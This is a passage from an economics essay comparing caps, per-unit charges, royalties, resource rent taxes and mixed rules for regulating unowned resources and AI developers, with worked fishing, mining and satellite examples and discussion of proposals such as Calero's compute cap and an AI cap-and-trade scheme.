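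The regulator could instead charge for the expected harm in advance, which would stop the release in this simple example. In the full model, though, an early trial release to some users also shows how harmful the system is. An optimistic developer expects good news, so it wants a larger trial than the regulator does, even after paying for the expected harm. To correct this, the tax would have to depend on what the developer privately believes. The regulator can't observe that, and if it asked, a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. A single tax rate for all developers doesn't solve the problem either, because the more optimistic ones would still run larger trials.

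Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. If the regulator expects the system to do more good than harm, it allows a full release at once. Otherwise it caps the number of users in a trial at the point where the information from one more user is no longer worth the expected harm. Once the results are in, it either approves the system for everyone or makes the developer withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know the developers' beliefs, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and wants a trial at least as large as the cap. They therefore all run trials of exactly that size.

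This result depends on some strong assumptions. A developer more pessimistic than the regulator might run too small a trial, and a cap wouldn't make it run a larger one. In the 2023 version, developers could also choose how innovative to make their systems, and testing combined with approval then no longer guaranteed the best result. The comparison also assumes a constant tax per user. According to the 2026 paper, a tax that jumps suddenly, confiscating a developer's revenue if it departs from the right number of users, would work as well as the cap, though such a tax is close to a cap itself. This illustrates Kaplow and Shavell's argument that sufficiently flexible taxes can match or beat quantity limits, which a later section covers.

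Developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily. The paper cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to reveal risks before a wider launch.

A regulator could run a trial for an unowned resource by letting the acquirer take a small amount, studying the damage and then deciding about the rest. For example, it could have allowed SpaceX a few thousand computing satellites first, instead of setting deadlines for launching many more. But a trial is useful only if the regulator can reverse it. When a release can't be undone, the best policy in the model is to allow or forbid it at the start, according to the expected harm. So a trial would suit low orbits, which clear fairly soon, better than high ones.

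Limited liability also weakens charges for past harm more than charges paid in advance. A fee that SpaceX paid before each launch would be hard to escape, but a bill for a collision ten years later might exceed what the company could pay. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when developers and the regulator agree about the risks, taxes in advance do better than taxes on realised harm, though testing and approval still lead to the best result. A cap avoids the problem only if the rule-setter can stop companies from exceeding it, for example by refusing a launch licence. If the only penalty is a fine, a company with little to lose may ignore the cap.

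Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favourable to payments. He finds that a tax equal to a harmful technology's known harm always does at least as well, on average, as a ban on adopting it. Suppose a technology is worth $10 to its user and does $15 of harm, but research might raise its value to $20. Nobody would use it now under a $15 tax, but people would start if the research succeeded. A permanent ban would prevent that and remove any reason to do the research. Gans also finds that making users pay for harm after it happens often does better than restrictions in advance, because users then take into account harm that nobody has yet confirmed.

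The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions. Gans's model assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the risk, which removes the main problem that Guerreiro and colleagues study. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that payments for realised harm work well when developers know much more than the regulator, developers and the regulator mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce the payments. Current disputes about AI risk, both among leading researchers and between companies and governments, suggest that developers and regulators often disagree about the risks.

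### Objections to planning for the worst

Kang's worst case, in which the heaviest users do all the harm, is extreme. A critic could say that a rule-setter who guards against it gives up real benefits for protection that will probably never be needed. In the pumping example, the ceiling costs $180 a day if the harm is evenly spread.

Kang replies that harm is often concentrated. He cites a finding that 8 per cent of American drinkers consume 51 per cent of the alcoholic drinks, and research showing that pollution from cars is very unevenly distributed. The drinking figure doesn't show that each of a heavy drinker's drinks does more harm than a light drinker's, but he also cites evidence that the harm from alcohol isn't simply proportional to consumption.

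Kang also considers a regulator who knows the highest and lowest harm that a unit could do, so the opponent can't assign all the harm to a tiny group. He works this out for activities that benefit others, where the best policy is a high subsidy on the first units and a lower one after that. The equivalent for harm would be a low charge up to some level of use and a high charge beyond it. If the high charge were more than anyone would pay, it would work as a ceiling.

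Another objection is that the worst-case test ignores probabilities, so a rule-setter who is fairly sure that the harm is evenly spread has to act as if they knew nothing. Defenders of the test can answer that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities when a resource is new, and that a precise number would only hide this. Hill's method from the previous section is a compromise that uses the worst of several plausible distributions instead of the worst conceivable pattern.

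Kang's regulator does need to know the average harm, though, which he justifies with examples such as vaccines, where health data provide an estimate. Nobody has such data for a million satellites. A regulator equally cautious about the average would have to use the highest figure it couldn't rule out. In the pumping example, once that figure reaches $19 a unit, the best ceiling is zero, so nobody may pump. If the true average is $2, this gives up about $5,000 a day.

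The test leaves out that loss because it counts an untouched resource as a gain of zero, however valuable the resource would have been. Regret includes the loss and can reverse the choice. Across all the ways of dividing the harm among the ten companies, the largest regret is $350 a day under the ceiling of 80 and $180 under the $2 charge. Kang notes the "limited normative scope" of his result for Weitzman's problem. The result describes what a regulator would choose if it wanted the best guarantee, but doesn't show that it should want one.

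Worst-case reasoning doesn't always favour quantities. Kang describes work by Mishra, Patil and Pavan on regulating a monopoly, in which price rules and quantity rules offer the same worst-case guarantee. Their regulator first finds all the rules with the best guarantee, then uses its best guess about the market to choose among them. This would answer the complaint that worst-case reasoning ignores probabilities if several rules tied for the best guarantee. In Kang's model, only one pattern of use achieves the best guarantee, so a regulator who wanted to use its best guess would have to accept a slightly lower one.

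## What a percentage share does that a fixed charge does not

A cap or fixed charge stays at the number the rule-setter picked in advance, whereas the amount other people receive from a percentage share rises and falls with the resource's value. But people use the word "share" for three rules that affect the acquirer in very different ways.

One kind of cap reserves part of the resource for others, and the acquirer may not use that part. In deep-sea mining, for example, the treaty text in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) has mining companies contribute areas of seabed to the Authority, which reserves them for its own mining body, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise leaves an area unused for at least 15 years, the company that contributed it may apply to mine it, as long as it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The reserved ore becomes more valuable when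 metal prices rise, and nobody has to calculate by how much.

Another rule is a royalty, which takes a percentage of the proceeds (the acquirer's sales revenue before costs). It works like a charge that rises and falls with the selling price. Draft regulations from the International Seabed Authority (2023) would make seabed miners pay a royalty from the start of commercial production. The remaining rule takes a percentage of profit. As in the satellite example at the start, it mostly changes who gains.

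### When taking costs almost nothing

Suppose an AI company's robots collect a mineral that nobody owns (all the numbers in this section's examples are invented). The first unit each day sells for $100, and each further unit sells for $1 less than the one before. Under a royalty of s, the company keeps a fraction 1 − s of the price. If each unit costs c to collect, the company stops at the quantity q where

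(1 − s)(100 − q) = c.

| Royalty | Units taken if each costs $20 | Paid to others | Units taken if they cost nothing | Paid to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | $0 | 100 | $0 |
| 25% | 73.3 | $1,161 | 100 | $1,250 |
| 50% | 60 | $2,100 | 100 | $2,500 |
| 75% | 20 | $1,350 | 100 | $3,750 |

When each unit costs $20, the royalty reduces how much the company takes, and a 75 per cent royalty reduces it so much that others receive less than they would at 50 per cent. When the units cost nothing, the company takes all 100 under any royalty below 100 per cent, because it still keeps part of the price of each unit. Proceeds then equal profit, so the royalty is a share of profit. A share of profit doesn't reduce how much the company takes even when costs are high. At $20 a unit, the company makes the most profit by taking 80 units, whether it keeps all of the profit or only half.

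A royalty restrains the company less as taking the resource gets cheaper. When each unit costs $20 to take, a 50 per cent royalty and a charge of $20 per unit both lead the company to take 60 units. If better robots halve that cost, it takes 80 units under the royalty and 70 under the charge. If the cost falls to zero, it takes 100 under the royalty and 80 under the charge. AI companies may be unusually good at cutting these costs, for instance by having their systems design the next generation of robots.

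The royalty still compensates other people, but it can't exceed the $5,000 that the 100 units sell for, so it can't fully compensate them if taking the units does $6,000 of harm. A $60 charge would have kept the company to 40 units.

### When the selling price is a surprise

A royalty can restrain an acquirer better than a charge when the rule-setter misjudges the price. In the fishing example from the second section, suppose the rule-setter expects fish to sell for $120 a tonne. The first tonne costs $20 to catch, and each further tonne costs $1 more than the one before, so the fleet's marginal value is the same as before. At the expected price, a 30 per cent royalty is $36 a tonne, which equals the best charge for the plentiful stock, and a 70 per cent royalty is $84, which equals the best charge for the depleted stock.

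| Stock | Price of fish | Ideal catch | Catch under the cap | Catch under the charge | Catch under the royalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | $130 | 72 | 64 | 74 | 71 |
| Plentiful | $110 | 56 | 64 | 54 | 57 |
| Depleted | $130 | 18 | 16 | 26 | 19 |
| Depleted | $110 | 14 | 16 | 6 | 13 |

The royalty does better than the charge and the cap for both stocks. For the plentiful stock it loses about 60 cents a day, compared with $2.50 under the charge and $40 under the cap. For the depleted stock it loses $2.50, compared with $160 under the charge and $10 under the cap. Under the 70 per cent royalty, the fleet keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar in the price, so a $10 rise adds three tonnes to its catch, compared with ten under the charge.

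This depends on why each further tonne is worth less to the fleet. Here, the fleet's costs rise while every tonne sells for the same price. In the mineral example, costs are constant and the selling price falls, and a royalty then restrains the company no better than a charge. If buyers offered $10 more for every unit, the company would take ten more units under either the 50 per cent royalty or the $20 charge. For an AI system that can copy itself, a small error in the percentage would be as damaging as a small error in a charge.

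The royalty also has no advantage over the fixed charge when costs turn out differently than expected. If each tonne of fish cost $10 more to catch, the fleet would catch ten tonnes fewer under either one. A fixed charge is ideal when every tonne does the same harm, and in that case a royalty makes the fleet respond slightly too little to the price.

When the resource proves valuable, payments to other people rise more under a percentage royalty than under a fixed charge. If buyers offer $10 more for the mineral, these payments rise from $2,100 to $2,625 a day under the royalty, but only from $1,200 to $1,400 under the charge. The rule-setter can give others part of this gain without forecasting the price, but it still needs a forecast to choose a percentage that limits extraction to the right amount.

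### Taxing only the exceptional profit

Royalties can stop worthwhile projects. Suppose a company must spend $100 million on a mine this year to earn revenue next year, and its investors want a 10 per cent return, so the mine must bring in at least $110 million. A mine that brings in $115 million is worth opening. But a 10 per cent royalty would take $11.5 million of that and leave $103.5 million, so the company wouldn't open it.

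The economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a resource rent tax in 1975 to reduce this problem. Rent here means profit beyond what makes a project worthwhile to investors. The company pays tax only on revenue above its accumulated spending plus interest. With 10 per cent interest and a 40 per cent tax rate, the company pays $2 million on the same mine and still opens it. If the ore is rich and the mine brings in $300 million, the tax raises $76 million, compared with $30 million from the royalty.

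The government's income is less certain, since it gets nothing from a mine that does poorly. In *The state of resource taxation in Australia*, Fraser weighed the extra revenue against this risk and found it worthwhile to move away from percentage royalties. He also estimated how much tax revenue Australia gave up by using royalties on the North West Shelf, a large offshore gas project.

However, Garnaut and Clunies Ross (1979) concede in *The Neutrality of the Resource Rent Tax* that the tax leaves investment decisions unchanged only if its interest rate correctly reflects the discount rate that investors use. If investors in the example wanted a 15 per cent return, a mine bringing in $116 million would be worth opening without the tax but not with it. The rule-setter could choose a separate rate for every project, but Garnaut and Clunies Ross say this would take a great deal of information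 and make business more uncertain.

The tax can also deter investment if the government doesn't share losses. Suppose the $100 million mine has an even chance of bringing in $230 million or nothing. It brings in $115 million on average, so without the tax, a company that cares only about averages would open it. The tax takes $48 million if the mine succeeds and gives nothing back if it fails, so the average falls to $91 million and the company stays away. Lund (2015), in *Optimal resource rent taxation when nations are credit constrained*, notes that the tax can be neutral only if governments guarantee to cover their share of losses, with payouts if necessary. In the example, the government would have to pay the company $44 million after a failure. Lund thinks many countries will be unable or unwilling to take such risks. For orbital data centres, which SpaceX says may never be profitable,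 a government might have to promise large payouts.

Emerson and Garnaut (1984), in *Mineral Leasing Policy*, recommend combining a tax on rent with competitive bids that companies pay upfront. The best mix depends heavily on how investors respond to risk. Bidding shifts the forecasting to the companies, but it also makes them pay before anyone knows what the deposit contains.

A perfectly neutral rent tax would not reduce mining. That is useful if the government wants mines to open, but it means the tax does nothing about the harm mining causes to others. Faivre and Cen (2026) make a similar point in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* about windfall taxes on the developers of large AI models. Such taxes collect money from the firms that gain most, even when nobody can trace the harm to a particular use, but they don't put a price on each harmful act.

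### Uses that nobody thought of

An AI system might find ways to use a resource that the rule-setter never considered. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a similar problem, in which one person hires another without knowing everything the other can do. In the terms used here, the rule-setter knows at least one worthwhile way for the acquirer to use the resource, but there may be any number of others. The rule-setter judges each rule by the least that other people could end up receiving.

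In Carroll's example, the acquirer keeps a third of the proceeds and pays its own costs, and others get two thirds. The rule-setter knows of one use that would leave the acquirer with $400 after costs. The acquirer will choose a different use only if that also leaves it with at least $400, so its third must be worth at least $400. The other two thirds are then worth at least $800, whichever use the acquirer chooses.

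Carroll proves that no other way of dividing the proceeds gives a better guarantee than some fixed percentage. If a rule paid the acquirer a bonus for reaching a target, for example, the acquirer might find an easy way to reach it that leaves little for anyone else. Under a fixed percentage, as *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains, any unknown action that benefits the acquirer also benefits the people who receive the rest. A charge per unit doesn't have this property, because an acquirer that found a way to earn the same amount from a tenth of the units would pay nine tenths less.

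The best percentage depends on costs. If the known use brings in y and costs c, the acquirer should keep a fraction √(c/y). When the known use brings in $100 and costs $25, the acquirer keeps half, and others are guaranteed at least $25. They get exactly $25 in the worst case, where the acquirer switches to an unknown use that costs nothing and brings in $50, which leaves the acquirer just as well off. If the known use costs only $4, the acquirer should keep a fifth, and others are guaranteed at least $64. So when the use costs almost nothing, others can claim almost all the revenue and the acquirer still has a reason to use the resource.

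Carroll's result holds only for rules that don't use randomness. According to *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024), the economist Kambhampati later showed that choosing at random between two percentages gives a strictly better guarantee on average. Few governments would set a royalty at random, but the finding weakens the claim that one fixed percentage is the best possible rule.

A larger gap for unowned resources is that Carroll's model counts only the proceeds, not the damage to others. Suppose an AI system finds a new way to mine that earns an extra $10 and poisons $100 worth of fish. Under an even split, other people receive $5 and lose $100. The guarantee covers only what others are paid, so a rule-setter worried about damage would still need a cap or a charge.

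### Valuing what the acquirer never sells

Carroll also assumes that both sides can see the proceeds. That is reasonable for fish sold at a port, but an AI system might use electricity to train its successor, or asteroid metal to build more robots, and sell nothing. The rule-setter then has no proceeds to take a percentage of.

Under Article 82 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982), a coastal state that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay other states a share of the value or volume of production. It pays nothing for the first five years at a site, then 1 per cent in the sixth year, rising to 7 per cent from the twelfth. A study for the International Seabed Authority (2009) compares this to a royalty, although the states that receive the money don't own the resource. But under the article, production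 "does not include resources used in connection with exploitation". For an oil platform, that presumably means things like gas burned to run the pumps. If a similar rule applied to robots that turned most of their ore into more robots, nearly all the ore might be exempt until the company shipped some away.

Exempting in-house use also encourages it. Under a 50 per cent royalty on sales, a company would rather use a unit worth $51 to itself than sell it to someone who would pay $100, because it would keep only $50 from the sale. Faivre and Cen describe a related problem with a percentage tax on purchases of data-centre computing, which large firms could avoid by building their own data centres. A government could tax internal use as well, but they think this would make sense only as a fixed amount per unit, such as per hour of server time, so the tax would have the weaknesses of a fixed charge.

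The rule-setter could instead use the market price of the same thing elsewhere. This works for electricity, which has a grid price, but hardly for metal that nobody else can reach. Or the rule-setter could collect the share in kind, which Article 82 also allows, and would then have to weigh the ore but not value it. The recipients must be able to use or sell what they get, though, and a tonne of ore in orbit is worth little to a country without spacecraft.

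A percentage of profit would capture gains from in-house use if they eventually raised the company's profit, but that could take years. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A company that kept spending its revenue on more computing could report no profit for a long time while its use of the resource grew.

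Some politicians want the public to own part of the companies instead. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on AI companies, payable in their own stock, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Taking stock avoids the need to value each use of a resource, because a shareholder owns part of everything a company has, including the robots and models it built for itself. But the public could wait a long time for money if the company paid no dividends.

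The bill would still need to define which companies owe the tax and which parts of them count. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Those companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else. The AI company could not own part of a non-AI business, belong to one, or share officers or directors with one. This might create prices where none exist now, because an AI business that had served only its parent company would have to sell to it as an outside customer. But whether a company owes the tax would still depend on sales, so a company that kept its AI system entirely for its own use might have no receipts from AI and owe nothing, however much of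 a resource the system used.

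## Mixed instruments, dividing a cap and revising the rule

A cap or a fixed charge is a single number, and no single number suits every value a resource may turn out to have. For the depleted fish stock, the ideal catch is 18 tonnes a day when the price of fish is high and 14 when it is low. The best cap, 16 tonnes, loses $10 a day, and the best charge, $84 a tonne, loses $160. A rule with a few more numbers can do better than either.

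### A cap with a price floor and a price ceiling

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed using a cap and charges together, so that each makes up for the other's failures. As Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) explain in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, the regulator issues a fixed number of tradable licences. A company pays a penalty for each unit not covered by a licence and receives a smaller subsidy for each licence it doesn't use. The price of a licence stays between the subsidy and the penalty, because nobody would sell one for less than the subsidy or buy one for more than the penalty.

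For the depleted stock, suppose the rule-setter issues licences for 16 tonnes a day, with a price ceiling of $92 and a floor of $76. When fish prices are high, the next tonne after the 16th is worth about $94 to the fleet, so it pays the $92 penalty on each extra tonne and catches 18 tonnes. When prices are low, the 16th tonne is worth about $74, so the fleet gives up two licences for $76 each and stops at 14. The catch is ideal in both cases, so the loss is zero.

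The rule produces exactly the ideal catch only because there are two possible prices and the rule-setter knows both. If the price moved by $20 instead of $10, the fleet would catch 28 or 4 tonnes, against an ideal of 20 or 12. The rule would then lose $160 a day, compared with $40 under the plain cap, because a large shock pushes the fleet past the floor or ceiling, where the rule works like a fixed charge. If the price moved by $5, the fleet would stay at 16 tonnes and the floor and ceiling would have no effect.

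The mixture still helps when many prices are possible. If the price is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 below expectations to $10 above, the best floor and ceiling are about $77 and $91. The average loss is about $1.50 a day, compared with $3.33 under the cap and $53 under the charge. Roberts and Spence also described a version with many kinds of licence, each with its own price, which follows the harm curve in small steps. But Kennedy and colleagues point out that the regulator needs a lot of information, including how companies' actual costs vary, to set even one floor and one ceiling correctly.

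### A charge that rises with the harm

In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) think economists have drawn the wrong lesson from Weitzman. His result that caps are sometimes better than charges holds only if every unit must carry the same charge. They see no good reason for this restriction, since taxpayers already cope with income tax rates that rise with income.

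In the fishing example, the rule-setter could charge 20 + 4q dollars for the next tonne once the fleet has caught q tonnes, which equals the harm that tonne does. The fleet would stop at 18 tonnes when prices are high and at 14 when they are low. Unlike the floor and ceiling, this would also work for a price that nobody had thought of. The rule-setter would need to know only the harm curve, whereas finding the best cap or fixed charge also requires an estimate of what fish are worth to the fleet. If the rule-setter is unsure about the harm, Kaplow and Shavell show that a charge equal to the expected harm of each unit gives the best result possible without better information. They add that a cap is an extreme form of rising charge, zero up to the limit and prohibitive after it. *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* (Kaplow, 2010) applies the same principle to both carbon taxes and permits.

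This argument for charges is weaker for unowned resources than for pollution. Like Weitzman, Kaplow and Shavell think that shocks to value and harm are usually unrelated. They accept that correlated shocks would change the best schedule, though it would still be better than a cap. The correlation can be strong when other people want the same resource as the acquirer, as explained in the third section.

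Suppose that harm rises by b dollars, on average, for each dollar by which the value exceeds expectations. A large catch is then a sign that fish are valuable, and therefore that each tonne does more harm than usual. The slope of the charge should therefore be (d + bv)/(1 − b) instead of d. For the plentiful stock, where d is 0.25 and v is 1, a b of one half raises the slope from 25 cents a tonne to $1.50. As b approaches 1, the slope grows without limit, and the best rising charge becomes a cap. So the rule-setter has to know b as well as the harm curve. For something like asteroid ore, which later users may want as much as the first one does, b could be close to 1.

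The rule-setter must also be able to charge for the thing that does the harm. In *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, Kang (2024) finds that when a regulator can tax only a good whose units do different amounts of harm, bans and other quantity controls can be the best rule. A charge on satellites is a tax of this kind, because some satellites are much more dangerous than others.

### The same schedule for several acquirers

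With several acquirers, the harm of one more tonne depends on their total catch, so the right charge for each can't be worked out from its own catch alone. Suppose two fleets share the depleted stock. The first tonne is worth $100 to each fleet, and each further tonne is worth $2 less than the one before. Each fleet's value per tonne can turn out $10 higher or lower than expected. Under the rising charge, each fleet pays 20 + 8q dollars for its next tonne, where q is its own catch. This charge equals the harm of the next tonne when both fleets have caught 8 tonnes.

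| Rule | Daily loss if both values move together | Daily loss if they move in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge of $84 | $160 | $0 |
| Cap of 8 tonnes each, no trading | $10 | $50 |
| Tradable cap of 16 tonnes | $10 | $0 |
| Rising charge, same for both | $0 | $32 |
| Tradable cap with floor and ceiling | $0 | $0 |

When the two fleets' values move in opposite directions, the fleet with the higher value should catch 13 tonnes and the other 3. The rising charge leads them to catch 9 and 7 instead, because the fleet that catches more pays more for its next tonne. Kennedy and colleagues study the general problem and conclude that the charge should rise more steeply with use when the uncertainty affects the whole industry, and less steeply when companies are known to differ.

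Kennedy and colleagues also simulated two polluting firms 30,000 times, adding the cost of cutting pollution to the cost of the remaining damage. Licences with a floor and a ceiling did best on average, with a combined cost 0.2 per cent above the minimum, compared with 0.3 per cent under one rising price for both firms and 0.7 per cent under the best fixed tax. The rising price had the mildest worst case, at under 3 per cent above the minimum, compared with 5 per cent under the licences and 12 per cent under the tax. Under the tax, the firms' own costs sometimes came to almost four times the ideal amount, even though these differences in combined cost look small. They lean towards the rising price because it is simpler, and because many water and electricity utilities already charge higher rates for heavy use.

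Kaplow and Shavell suggest two ways around the problem. The regulator could add up everyone's use at the end of each week and charge the rate that matches the total. Kaplow and Shavell expect companies to learn to predict this rate, as they predict the prices of their supplies. Alternatively, the regulator could issue numbered permits, each with a usage fee equal to the harm that unit causes. For the depleted stock, the first permit would cost $24 to use and the 18th $92. If the fleets used 18 permits, the first would sell for $68, so every tonne would cost $92 in total and both fleets would stop at the right point.

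Weitzman, in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, had already rejected rules under which a company's payment depends on what other companies do, because he thought companies would find them arbitrary and complicated and wouldn't accept the extra risk. He looked instead for the best rule that depends only on a company's own actions. In straightforward cases, it is a price plus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target. With a single fleet, a price of $84 at a target of 16 tonnes, plus a penalty that adds $4 to the price for each tonne above the target, is equivalent to the charge of 20 + 4q. With two fleets whose values vary independently, each would have a target of 8 tonnes, and the rule would lose about $13 a day on average, less than a fixed charge ($80) but more than a plain tradable cap ($5).

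Nobody seems to have tried a steadily rising charge on an unowned resource, but Berglann (2005), in *Fisheries Management under Uncertainty using Non-linear Fees*, simulated one for a fishery in which fish become harder to find as they get scarcer. The regulator was unsure of both the stock and the fishers' costs. The rising charge made the long-run value of the fishery about 4 per cent higher than a fixed fee did, and 27 per cent higher than a quota did. When Berglann set each rule to produce the same expected catch, the rising charge also gave the lowest chance of extinction, up to 60 per cent lower than under the quota. The fixed fee was riskier than the quota for some medium stock sizes. When the regulator knew the costs, the best rising charge was almost flat, as Weitzman's work on landing fees would suggest. These figures come from one invented fishery, so the ranking matters more than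 the percentages.

### A mixed rule for AI research

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Felipe Calero, 2026) proposes the most detailed mixed rule for AI. Calero isn't sure that anyone should slow AI down, but asks which tools governments should use if they decide to. He mainly targets research computing, which is all the computing power a company uses to develop its models, including running experiments and generating training data. He estimates that final training runs use only about a tenth of this, though the figure comes mainly from one company in one year.

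He proposes a hard cap on each company's research computing per year and a progressive tax on use below the cap, with a threshold high enough to spare small companies. A separate cap on any single training run would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one enormous model, and would be harder to evade. He would also raise a company's cap if regulators approved its evidence that it could manage faster progress safely.

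Calero combines a cap with a tax because he expects different harms to grow in different ways. He favours a cap for harm from misaligned systems or catastrophic misuse, which he expects to come suddenly once models pass some level of capability. He favours a tax for other social harms, which rise more smoothly as people run out of time to adapt. The tax also lets the most valuable research continue, and companies can exceed the expected amount if research becomes more valuable to them. He admits that the tax therefore restrains them less over time.

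The overall shape is close to what Kaplow and Shavell recommend, with a charge that rises until it becomes prohibitive. As the aquifer example in the fourth section showed, a charge can match sudden harm if nobody knows where the harm begins, but the charge may have to be enormous. Suppose a company will cause a $10 trillion disaster somewhere between 50 and 150 units of research computing, and every point in this range is equally likely. Each unit after the 50th then adds $100 billion of expected harm, and no company would pay a charge that high. The rule is effectively a cap at 50 units, the lowest point at which the disaster could happen. The charge acts as a cap more because the disaster would be so bad than because it would be sudden.

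Calero mentions another reason in a footnote, which may be a better one. A tax leaves computing with whoever will pay most for it, and those companies may be the most dangerous, for instance because their AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Value and harm would then rise together, which favours a cap even if harm rises smoothly. Such a company's marginal value might also fall very slowly, since each improvement makes the next unit of computing more useful, so a tax would give the regulator little control over how much computing the company used.

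The yearly limit on each company is harder to defend. Much of the harm depends on what the whole industry has learned over many years, and ten companies at their caps would learn more than two. Calero accepts that limits on each company might need an industry-wide limit as well, that companies could split up to escape the caps, and that the caps would restrain only the leaders while others caught up. He decided against tradable permits because a unit of computing does a different amount of harm in frontier research than at a start-up. Offering safer companies a higher cap deals with this difference directly. Kang's work on ceilings showed that a payment schedule based on quantity alone can't get companies to reveal how harmful they are.

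To address unemployment, Calero proposes a tax on AI use that would be higher for more capable systems, but only if the more capable systems turn out to be the ones replacing workers. He considers this proposal more tentative. Capability is hard to measure, and if the tax were too high, customers would switch to freely available models they can run themselves.

### Who gets the units under a cap

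A cap sets how much acquirers take in total, but someone still has to decide how to divide it. Economists usually recommend selling the units, so that they go to whoever will pay most. Weitzman (1974), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, asks whether selling them gets them to those who need them most. The comparisons so far have counted a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, but in this paper he gives more weight to a poor person's dollar.

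Suppose a river in a drought can supply 60 units of water per user. Some users need water more than others, and some are richer. The price is set so that purchases average 60 units.

| User | Purchase if wealth differs a little | Purchase if wealth differs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Greater need, richer | 90 | 110 |
| Greater need, poorer | 70 | 50 |
| Smaller need, richer | 50 | 70 |
| Smaller need, poorer | 30 | 10 |

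When wealth differs a little, users with a greater need always get more water, and selling it is better than giving everyone 60 units. When wealth differs a lot, a rich user with a small need buys more than a poor user with a great one, and equal rations are better. In Weitzman's model, the advantage of prices over rations is

(N − W)/2B,

where N is the variance in purchases that comes from differences in need, W is the variance that comes from differences in wealth, and B measures how strongly purchases respond to the price. In the example, N is 400 and W is either 100 or 900. Put another way, prices are better if more than half of the variance in purchases would remain among people with the same income.

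An AI company with billions of dollars from investors could outbid farmers for a river's water even if it could easily manage with less. But a charge or an auction raises money, and Weitzman warns that who receives it "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". Farmers might prefer the auction if the money went to them. Equal rations that people can resell also compensate those who give up their water, and everyone who trades is better off. Even so, he points out, the people who need the water most may not get it. He thinks this matters mainly for goods that society treats as something like a right, such as basic food or medical care. Drinking water would presumably qualify, unlike room for satellites.

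### When trading does harm

Trading can also go wrong when a unit in one place is not equivalent to a unit in another. Suppose two separate, depleted fish stocks each have a cap of 16 tonnes, and one kind of fish sells for $10 more than expected and the other for $10 less. With separate caps, each fleet's catch is 2 tonnes from the ideal and the total loss is $20 a day. If the fleets can trade, the fleet with the more valuable fish buys licences until it catches 26 tonnes and the other catches 6. These are the same catches as under the $84 charge, and the loss is $320 a day.

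The economist Williams generalises this in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*. If the harm in one place doesn't depend on how much acquirers take in the other, tradable caps are never the best instrument. Roughly, where harm is steep enough to favour caps, separate caps are better than tradable ones because they stop acquirers from taking too much in any one place. A charge is better where harm is flat enough to favour it, because it lets the total vary as well as the split between places. For satellites, this is an argument against letting a company exchange a slot at 500 kilometres for one at 1,000. Calero's objection to trading research computing is similar.

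Williams applies the same reasoning to time. Companies may save unused permits for later years if the harm comes from the total that builds up over time, but not if it comes from the current rate of use. So it might be reasonable to let an AI company save permits to emit carbon dioxide, but letting it save electricity permits could be dangerous, because it might use them all on one hot afternoon.

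The proposal in *AI Cap-and-Trade* allows saving, trading and free allocation. It covers only the computing that companies use to run models for customers, since the proposal's authors fear that a cap on training would harm research. Each company's yearly allowance of power would be

computing used × benchmark power per operation × an adjustment factor.

A company whose chips need less power than the benchmark can sell its spare allowances, which rewards efficiency and is intended to help start-ups and smaller firms. Free allocation is meant to keep companies from moving abroad.

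Yet this formula doesn't cap the total. A company that doubles its computing also doubles its allowance, after a delay if regulators use an average of past years. If its chips exactly match the benchmark and the adjustment factor is 1, it can run as much as before. In the proposal's model, a company's computing depends on its costs and the price of an allowance, but not on how many allowances it received. For example, when computing costs 1 cent per unit and an allowance costs 1 cent, a company reduces its computing from 10 units to about 7, whether it received 2 allowances or 20. The cap therefore works like a charge of 1 cent. This price is an assumption of the model, but in a real market allowances would be worth something only if they were scarce. If chip efficiency improved faster than regulators tightened the benchmark, the price could fall close to zero.

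### Learning from how acquirers respond

Weitzman's comparison depends on the rule staying fixed for a while. If the rule-setter could adjust it instantly, a cap and a charge would again be equivalent. Kaplow and Shavell think that regulators can get fairly close to this. When a company pays a charge, the amount it takes reveals something about its costs, so the regulator can correct the charge. A fixed cap reveals nothing, because the company takes what the cap allows, unless companies can trade permits, in which case the permit price is informative. The regulator can issue more permits when that price is above the harm of one more unit and fewer when it is below. Karp and Traeger have since proposed a "smart" cap that adjusts to the permit price automatically.

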